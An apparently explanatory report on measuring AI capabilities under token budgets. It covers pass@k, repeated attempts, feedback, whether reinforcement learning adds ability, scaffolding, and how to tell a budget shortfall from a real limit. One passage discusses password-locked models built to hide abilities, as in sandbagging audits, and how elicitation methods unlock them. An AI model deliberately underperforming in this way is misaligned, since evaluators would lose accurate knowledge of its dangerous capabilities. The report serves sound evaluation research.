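A higher curve can mean that a model solves more tasks or that it solves the same tasks more reliably. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks in 80% of runs and never solves the others, for an average of 40%. A new model could average 50% by solving the same 50 tasks every time, or by solving about 62 tasks in 80% of runs. Someone assessing a dangerous capability usually wants to know whether the new model can do something the old one couldn't, which is true only in the second case.

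McFadyen and colleagues therefore split progress between models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, a rule that excludes one-off lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how many tokens the model writes to solve them.

These estimates compare the oldest model with the newest on a task of average difficulty. Reach improved on all six benchmarks with more than one task. The chance that a task was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking tasks, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the hacking tasks and TerminalBench, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

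Token efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. On the hacking tasks, the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens per solved task as the oldest. On SWE-Bench Pro, it wrote about four-fifths as many. Efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These comparisons are slightly unfair to newer models, which also solve harder tasks that need more tokens. Among tasks that every model could solve, the reduction in tokens remained on all four benchmarks, although it shrank from about 75% to about 60% on the hacking tasks.

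AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An evaluator who retests only the tasks an older model failed will miss these regressions.

AISI is now trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether reach has stopped growing. Reach is a sensible choice because the average curve can keep rising after reach has levelled off, as the model solves the same tasks more often.

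### How the budget changes the apparent speed of progress

Because newer models make better use of large budgets, the size of the budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI used the same runs to estimate time horizons at several budgets, counting a success only if it came within the given budget. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of solving hacking tasks that take an expert roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours.

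For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend in these horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, using the same models and tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Horizons that double every 80 days grow about 24-fold in a year, while horizons that double every 50 days grow about 160-fold.

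AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months also used a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It is slower because it covers late 2024 to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on any one release.

The 14-hour figure is much less reliable. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours and only six took 8 hours or more, so the estimate appears to exceed the length of any task used to produce it. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

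The 2-hour figure is odd too. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time without the cap. A model that does so well on the longest tasks should have a horizon far above 2 hours, unless it fails many shorter ones. AISI describes the July figures as rough, and they come from a statistical fit across models and tasks. The direction of the effect seems much better established than the exact horizons.

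### Tests with very large budgets

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, tests models with a budget large enough for work that would take a person weeks. The model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. It can use the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or go online. The benchmark has 25 programs, and a solution counts only if it passes every test, including tests the model never sees.

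Many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, but MirrorCode's original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per run, and more for the largest programs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of biology tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure, so an evaluator who recorded only full solutions would miss how close they were.

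When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported. No model solved any of the largest tasks, although models that failed typically passed at least 90% of the tests. The original programs are public, so some of the success may come from memory. Epoch AI screened for this and found that models had rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember. It concluded that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

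Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens per run but limits each run to 7 days. One run in the original experiments lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so the 7-day limit would have stopped it less than halfway through. A slow model working on a large program may therefore run out of time before it runs out of tokens, and a tenfold increase in the token budget might make no difference. Epoch AI also warns that the leaderboard scores are not comparable with the original ones, because the programs and languages also differ.

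Other tests of large software projects need budgets of a similar size. Rishi Desai of Abundant AI, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, described one called SWE-Marathon. The average run used 31 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. The best agent at the time solved 26% of the tasks. A cap of 50 million tokens would have been well above the average, but it would have stopped the longest run after about 6% of its tokens.

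### When to stop raising the cap

In the hacking tests that AISI ran with Irregular, every doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. The evaluator should therefore multiply the cap at each step, since adding a fixed amount soon makes no visible difference. Each further point also takes more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds 2 points, a gain of 10 points needs a budget 32 times as large, which means going from 50 million tokens to 1.6 billion.

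Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget cap, almost nothing succeeds and the cost per success is high. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again as more of the money is spent on runs that won't succeed. AISI recommends using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending.

An invented example shows a problem with using it to measure capability. Tokens cost $0.20 per million, and an evaluator makes 100 runs:

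| Cap | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5 | $39 | $7.80 |
| 10 million | 25 | $175 | $7.00 |
| 50 million | 35 | $725 | $20.70 |

Cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, but the success rate is still rising there. The extra 10 successes at 50 million tokens cost $55 each, which would be poor value for a company automating routine work but very cheap for a criminal breaking into a bank. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what a model can do economically, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, the token cap should depend on what a single success is worth to an attacker.

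The success curve may flatten before the budget runs out. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Models trained with more computing power also scored higher at any budget. Making up for a tenfold cut in training computation took roughly 25 times as much computation at test time, so a larger test budget is an inefficient substitute for a better model. AISI's rising curves are consistent with these findings, because a curve that is still rising at 50 million tokens may level off at 500 million.

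Evaluators can free up compute for a higher cap partly by making fewer repeat runs where the answer is already clear. AISI, which says that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, released a tool for this in 2026. The tool, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, stops repeating a task or a whole group of tasks once the estimated score is precise enough or further runs no longer change its uncertainty. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. The reduction would be smaller for a test with only five planned runs per task. The tool also requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be the most important result in a test of dangerous capabilities.

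## Spending the budget: long runs, repeated attempts, feedback and tools

An evaluator with a budget of 50 million tokens can use it all on one run or split it into ten separate runs of 5 million. The evaluator also decides how many times the model may answer, whether to tell it when an answer is wrong, and which tools to give it. On some tests these choices matter more than the size of the budget.

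### The probability of at least one success

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability that $k$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^k$. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If $n$ runs produce $c$ successes, putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ in the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. For example, a model with a 50% chance of success has a pass@2 of 75%. If the evaluator makes two runs, the formula gives 0% when both fail, 75% when one succeeds and 100% when both succeed. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average estimate is only 62.5%.

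The standard estimator avoids this by counting. Out of all the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, it finds the share that include at least one success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only failures (zero if there are fewer than $k$ failures). In the example with two runs, the estimate is 0% when both fail and 100% otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 75%. With 10 runs and 2 successes, the estimate of pass@5 is $1-56/252$, or 78%. The evaluator needs at least $k$ runs per task, so five runs aren't enough to estimate pass@10.

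The average success rate over tasks isn't enough to predict how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of runs on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it solves every task with probability 0.2, so pass@10 is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. On the second, it solves half the tasks with probability 0.4 and never solves the rest. Pass@10 is then over 99% for the first half and zero for the other, or 50% overall. Putting the 20% average into the formula would give 89% for both benchmarks. This shortcut overestimates pass@k unless all tasks are equally hard, so evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

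### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed total budget, doing more runs makes each one shorter. Suppose one run of 10 million tokens solves a task 60% of the time. Ten runs of 1 million tokens are more likely to solve it only if each has more than about an 8.8% chance of success, since $1-(1-0.088)^{10}$ is roughly 60%. If the model needs 2 million tokens just to find its way around a computer system, all ten will fail.

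McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their five main benchmarks. They didn't need new runs, because they had recorded when each success occurred and could tell which ones would have fit within a tenth of the budget.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs sharing the budget | Total budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
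| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget added 19 points, more than the 12 points the model gained on average when the budget rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Because the questions are self-contained and the model had no tools, ten runs scored higher than one long run once each of the ten had about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model has to explore and change a large software project, each run needed at least 2.3 million tokens before splitting helped.

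The model received correctness feedback in five of the ten runs for each task, so the table mixes the effect of separate runs with some of the effect of feedback. Because there were only ten runs per task, pass@10 shows only whether any of them succeeded.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs, though the trends are rough because they rest on only six models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of a long run. Newer models also solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for repeated attempts to solve.

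*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three ways of spending up to $2 per problem on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site: repeated single calls that each asked for a complete solution, one long run by an agent that could execute and debug its code, and three shorter agent runs. At any given cost, the single calls solved the most problems. They also solved more per call to the model, so the cost of rereading a long history can't be the whole explanation. Some agents kept making small changes to an approach that couldn't work, when a fresh attempt might have found a better one.

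Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If an attempt costs $d$ dollars, a budget of $D$ dollars pays for $D/d$ attempts, and the logarithm of the probability that they all fail is $(D/d)\ln(1-p)$. The best method for a task is therefore the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{d}$$

At $0.20 per million tokens, a run of 10 million tokens costs $2. If it succeeds 60% of the time, its value is 0.46. A run of 1 million tokens that succeeds 10% of the time has a value of 0.53. Ten of these shorter runs also cost $2 and have a 65% chance of at least one success, so they are the better buy. The rule assumes independent attempts and applies to one task at a time. On a varied benchmark, a mixture of long and short runs may do better than either length alone.

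The Codeforces result has limits. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent scaffold, and their models included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which date from 2025. The site's automatic judge also checked every attempt, so nobody had to choose among them.

### Resubmission and feedback

A model can also submit several answers, one after another, within one run, as in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment. In runs without correctness feedback, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. With or without feedback, it got the same prompt to refine the answer or try something different.

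The table shows how many points the score rose between the first submission and the best one, and how many submissions it took to get 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions without feedback | Submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 |
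| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |

The effect of feedback was statistically clear only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On those two tests, successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without. Feedback therefore seems to have helped by keeping the model searching after a wrong answer, rather than by leading it to the right answer sooner.

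Feedback also reveals information about the answer. If a model is told that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, only the correct answer remains. With four options, four submissions are enough to try them all. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but an open question can also have few plausible answers. If a question asks which of six chemical elements a passage describes, 12 submissions are more than enough to try each one. An evaluator can measure this effect by giving the same feedback to a program that guesses among the plausible answers.

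### Choosing the right answer

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its submissions was right, so even the 9.3 points gained without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam depend on an answer key. A user without one would have a list of answers and would not be told which was right.

If each of ten independent answers has a 20% chance of being right, at least one is right 89% of the time, but a user who picks one at random still has only a 20% chance of getting a right answer.

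Voting, or taking the most common answer, is one way to choose among repeated attempts without an answer key, but it fails whenever a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested voting with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, after training it by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the model was right in 19% of single attempts and solved 40% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The most common of the 16 answers was right for 26% of the problems, so voting captured about a third of the possible gain.

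Models can sometimes choose their own best submission. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that models which reached a correct solution kept it, so the last submission was as good as the best. On HealthBench, the last submission scored lower than the best. A small pilot suggested that, on some benchmarks, a second model could recover much of this difference by picking among the submissions.

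Counting the best of several answers also favours those the grader mistakenly scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues checked their AI grader against two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so false passes can't explain much of the gain. On HealthBench, where scores run from 0 to 1, it scored 17% of the checked answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true for an average, but a task counts as solved if any one of ten runs scores above a threshold. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one of ten answers being scored more than 0.2 too high would be 84%. The errors tend to fall on the same questions, which lowers that figure, but some of HealthBench's large gain from ten runs may still come from grading errors.

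Whether an evaluator should supply correctness feedback depends on what the eventual user can check. An attacker knows at once when a break-in has worked. A programmer can run tests, although there may be none yet for a new feature. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to rule out each wrong diagnosis, ruling out nine takes three hours, and the evaluator should count that time in the budget.

### Whether training adds ability or makes it reliable

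Repeated attempts can also uncover abilities that a model shows only rarely. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 16% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. On tasks without an automatic checker, methods for choosing among the model's answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

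This result bears on the open question of what reinforcement learning does for reasoning models. If a base model (the model before this training) already solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the training may only make it succeed more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. They tested base models and their trained versions on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26% to 43%, while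 pass@256 fell.

The training method helps explain this. The model typically makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight 92% of the time. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it already solves fairly often. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses at large $k$ fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves.

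One objection is that base models may be guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

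Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six, a very small sample. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard. Wen and colleagues, however, cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which a trained model kept its lead on a set of programming problems. The measure Wen and colleagues use relies on an AI judge and requires complete reasoning, so a base model that skips steps can lose credit for a problem it has really solved.

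Recent experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning mostly match Yue and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues found that training raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on AIME from 10.3% to 19.8% but barely changed pass@256, which went from 61.6% to 61.4%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

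Zhang and colleagues also let the base model write almost everything, substituting the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. The trained model's tokens were evidently useful, but training had also made its answers less varied, which may have kept it from solving some problems at large $k$.

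Some evidence suggests that training can add ability. The strongest comes from Cai and colleagues, who gave models a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the edge of what they could solve in 256 attempts, then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone. Much of the gain may be due to the teacher, since the worked solutions gave the models something to reinforce.

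Training may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. The trained models also solved larger puzzles, and ones that needed combinations of steps they had not met in training. Neither result rules out that the base model could have solved some of these problems with enough attempts.

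In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small model was taught before reinforcement learning. They taught versions of the model to solve problems in an unfamiliar form of arithmetic by working forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or both. All the versions began at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version taught both methods reached at least 95%, because it had learned when to use each, while the others levelled off at 50% to 60%. Training also made the model better at carrying out a method it had already been taught, but the researchers never saw it develop a new one.

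Nearly all of this work uses small models and fairly short training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the early gains came largely from learning the required answer format, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, and these experiments can't show what that training achieves.

Much of the disagreement disappears once a claim about capability includes a budget and a success rate. A base model that needs 256 attempts and an answer key to solve a problem can solve it under those conditions, but not in a single attempt. Training that makes it succeed half the time greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, whether or not it teaches the model anything new. When a model's weights will be public, evaluators can take a rare success as a warning that someone could train the model to succeed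 more often. That training may not work, because some rare successes disappear in training. Failure in all 256 attempts also doesn't show that training with a teacher's help would fail.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Small changes to a prompt can have effects that are hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. Beginning with "Alright, I" gave 11.6%. Inserting "Wait" at certain section breaks, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to 4.5%. Scores varied by about two points between repeated runs of the same model, so the difference between the two openings may be due to chance, but the drop from inserting "Wait" is too large to be.

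A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if the model succeeds with a new prompt that contains no part of the solution, it already had the ability. A failure shows only that this prompt didn't work. When the model has a tool or a more elaborate scaffold, a success shows what the whole system can do, and someone without the tool may not be able to repeat it. A scaffold can also supply part of the solution, as when an engineer watches the agent fail at a task and then adds a step that tells it where to look.

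For this reason, under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators divide the tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the prompts and scaffold, and a test set, which they keep for the final measurement. Without that division, evaluators can mistake luck for progress. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The best prompt will score about 63% by chance, then fall back to around 50% on fresh tasks.

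METR's guidelines sort failures into three kinds and treat each differently.

- Spurious failures are easy to fix, and the evaluator may correct them even during the final test, by repairing the fault and repeating the run, or by counting the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to remedy them on the development set, but has to accept any that remain in the final test.
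- Tradeoffs have a fix that works for one task and may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but telling it to check less could let mistakes through elsewhere. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or work on the commonest ones in development and accept the rest.

Evaluators have to judge which failures are spurious and which are real, and the score depends on their decisions. METR treats a failure as spurious if an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it keeps happening in the same direction. Always assuming a task is easier than it is would count as spurious, but misjudging difficulty in both directions would not. A third party can check these decisions by reading the transcripts of failed runs.

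METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the evaluator has fitted the scaffold to those tasks. Scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess can earn high marks. If the total falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, someone may be using those decisions to make the model look weaker.

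At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it, which is a good test of whether the first team looked hard enough. METR had not yet used this procedure for a full evaluation when it published the guidelines.

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for researchers who compare methods. They have to choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data, and allow for differences between development and test tasks. AISI asks them to report methods that didn't work as well as those that did, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. A low score is also much better evidence of a limit when it comes with a record of what the researchers tried, such as 30 prompts, four scaffolds and two sets of tools. AISI regards the norms for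 more creative parts of the work, such as writing good prompts, as still developing.

### Testing the methods on hidden abilities

When every elicitation method fails, the model may lack the ability or the methods may be too weak. To separate these explanations, researchers can test the methods on a model whose ability they already know. METR suggests trying an evaluation procedure on a "password-locked" model, like those in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

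*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared elicitation methods on such models and on a version the researchers built to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to recover the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, was not. On a programming task, only further training unlocked the more resistant version. Combining methods generally helped, and the researchers recommend further training wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

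An evaluator who used only prompts on the programming task would have reported that the resistant model couldn't do it. But these researchers hid the abilities deliberately, using methods they understood. An ability that a model rarely shows because of how it happened to learn may be easier or harder to bring out.

Further training has the opposite weakness to prompting, because it can teach a model something it didn't know. If a model passes a chemistry test after studying 10,000 worked chemistry problems, its success is weak evidence of what it could do before. Training on only a few examples is less likely to teach a new skill. The evaluator can also give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. Whether the skill was already there matters less when the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could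 do with published weights.

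## Telling a shortage of budget from a lack of ability

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens, stopped too early or thrown away a correct answer. An evaluator can usually narrow this down with six questions:

1. Did the run end because it reached a limit?
2. If it didn't, how much of its budget had the model used?
3. Did the model reach a correct answer and then submit something else?
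4. Does the model succeed with a larger budget?
5. Does it succeed with a tool, such as one for running code?
6. Does it still fail after all this, on a task that somebody has shown to be solvable?

The record of the failed run answers questions 1 to 3, so it makes sense to ask them before paying for new runs.

### Runs that reached a limit

The software that runs a model usually records whether each answer ended because the model finished or because it reached the token limit. An evaluator should count the unfinished answers before looking at the score, because a scoring program will normally mark them wrong.

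Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, asked four open models the same 2,017 questions under seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096. The questions included GPQA, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Qwen-3 32B writes long reasoning before it answers, and even with 4,096 tokens it ran out of tokens before answering 59.7% of the GPQA questions. Its score could not exceed 40.3%, whatever its ability. Llama 3.3 70B ran out on only 0.5%. On a set of school maths problems, Qwen got 8% right with 256 tokens and 92% with 4,096.

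Leaving out the unfinished answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model tends to finish the easier questions. It can also change the ranking. On 500 competition maths problems, GPT-OSS 20B scored highest of four models at a limit of 4,096 tokens, with 71%, but Qwen led with 87% on the problems that all four finished. On GPQA, GPT-OSS still led Qwen by 86% to 65% on the 71 questions that all four finished, so the token limit probably doesn't explain all of Qwen's failures there.

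Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, translated a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks, such as finding emails and changing calendar events, from English into ten languages. Open models with a 131,000-token context window ran out of space in up to 20% of Mandarin runs, 34% of Japanese runs and 44% of Hindi runs. The researchers repeated these unfinished runs with each model's largest context window instead of dropping them. Without the larger window, a lack of space would have accounted for part of what looked like poor Hindi.

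They also found that the scaffold they used for the other models lost Kimi 2.6's reasoning and tool calls, so Kimi scored close to zero. In a different scaffold, it solved 66.5% of the English tasks at least once in three runs. A score near zero from a generally capable model is a good reason to look for a bug.

### Unspent budgets and discarded answers

Raising a limit has no effect on a model that stops before reaching it. Dahal and colleagues set limits of between 400 and 1,200 model calls for agents reconstructing a computer program. The simpler agent, which chose each move in a single step, scored about 64% with GPT-5.5 at every limit. When allowed 1,200 calls, it used only about 18% of them, or roughly 216, which is below even the smallest limit, so the apparent plateau in its scores doesn't show the effect of using more calls.

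The agent that weighed its next moves before acting used most of its calls, and its score rose by about 7 points over the same range. This agent also ran on GPT-5.5, so the flat line didn't show the limit of what the model could do. The researchers told every agent how much of its budget remained, so the early stops weren't caused by agents not knowing the limit. An evaluator should therefore plot the score against the budget a model used, not the budget it was given.

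Longer runs don't always help either. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent doubled its calls from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%, and it had scored slightly higher at the middle allowance.

Some runs contain a correct answer that the model never submits. Dahal and colleagues separate finding an answer from choosing it:

$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{finds a correct answer}) \times P(\text{submits it} \mid \text{finds one})$$

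Suppose two agents each score 40%. One finds a correct answer in 40% of runs and always submits it. The other finds a correct answer in 80% of runs but submits it in only half of those runs. A larger budget might help the first agent find more answers. The second mostly needs a better way to check its work, and a longer run could give it more wrong answers to choose from.

Models can be bad at judging what they have just written. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in its own olympiad proofs, it rated a correct proof above a flawed one only 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model reviewed the proofs in a separate step, the figure was 88%. If a run contains a correct answer that the model discarded, adding a review step may take less compute than raising the token budget.

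### How well models judge their budgets

To use a budget well, a model needs some idea of how much work remains. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that need a web search, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each one and asked the same model at every turn how much more budget it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

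In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on the warehouse task, where its range contained the true figure half the time. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

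Models that were better at a task didn't always make better estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, at 76%, but its estimated ranges contained the true figure 23% of the time, compared with 37% for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model that underestimates how much work remains may not abandon a bad approach or save tokens for a final check. Some failures under a fixed budget may therefore come from poor planning. An evaluator could test for this by repeating the task with the same budget and instructing the model to change its approach if nothing has worked by the time half the budget is used. Success would suggest that the model had enough tokens on the first attempt but used them badly.

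Lin and colleagues also tried stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That could be a good trade for a company paying for routine work, but it seems a poor one in a test of dangerous capabilities, because some of the stopped runs would have produced the successes the evaluator is looking for.

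### Failures that a larger budget does and doesn't fix

*LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) includes a clear case of a failure that more reasoning fixes. The paper used JevBench, a set of 231 questions where a model has to pick from listed options. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, got 81.4% right when it had to choose immediately, and anyone who saw only that score might have blamed the model's size. When it could reason first, within a token limit, it got 94.8% right, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its mistakes fell from 43 to 12 with no change to its weights. The best version that the researchers trained further but didn't allow to reason reached only 84.0%.

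Caciolai and colleagues found a weakness that more reasoning reduced only slightly. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish at the two highest effort settings they tested. English scores were ahead of those in the other languages by an average of 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher. The extra effort raised scores for all 12 combinations of non-English language and task type, by about 3 points on average, but English scores also rose by about 2 points, so most of the gap remained.

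These averages combine very different results. Japanese went from 10.7 points behind English to 1.9 on tasks that required the model to adapt to new information, but only from 19.5 points behind to 18.9 on tasks that required a series of actions. The experiment covered only one model and two effort settings, both high, so it doesn't show what happens to the gap when effort rises from a low level.

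The researchers attributed 55% of Opus 4.7's overall gap to the model, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the grading. They used AI agents to compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the diagnosis in 128 of 140 sampled cases. In one task, the user asked for events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions used words that mean job titles. The model failed all three runs in each of those languages, and a larger reasoning budget could not have corrected the translation.

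A model that fails a task every time may still have the ability being tested, because the task itself may contain an error. When Opus 4.7 solved a task in English but never in translation, translation errors caused 59% of the failed runs. When it solved the translated task in some runs but not others, the model's own mistakes caused 75% of the failures. If no model ever solves a task, an evaluator should have a person check it before counting it against the models.

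The model's own mistakes weren't always due to a lack of tokens. In Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi, it sometimes searched for a name in one script when the record used another. In many of these cases, it mentioned both spellings in its reasoning but searched for only one.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

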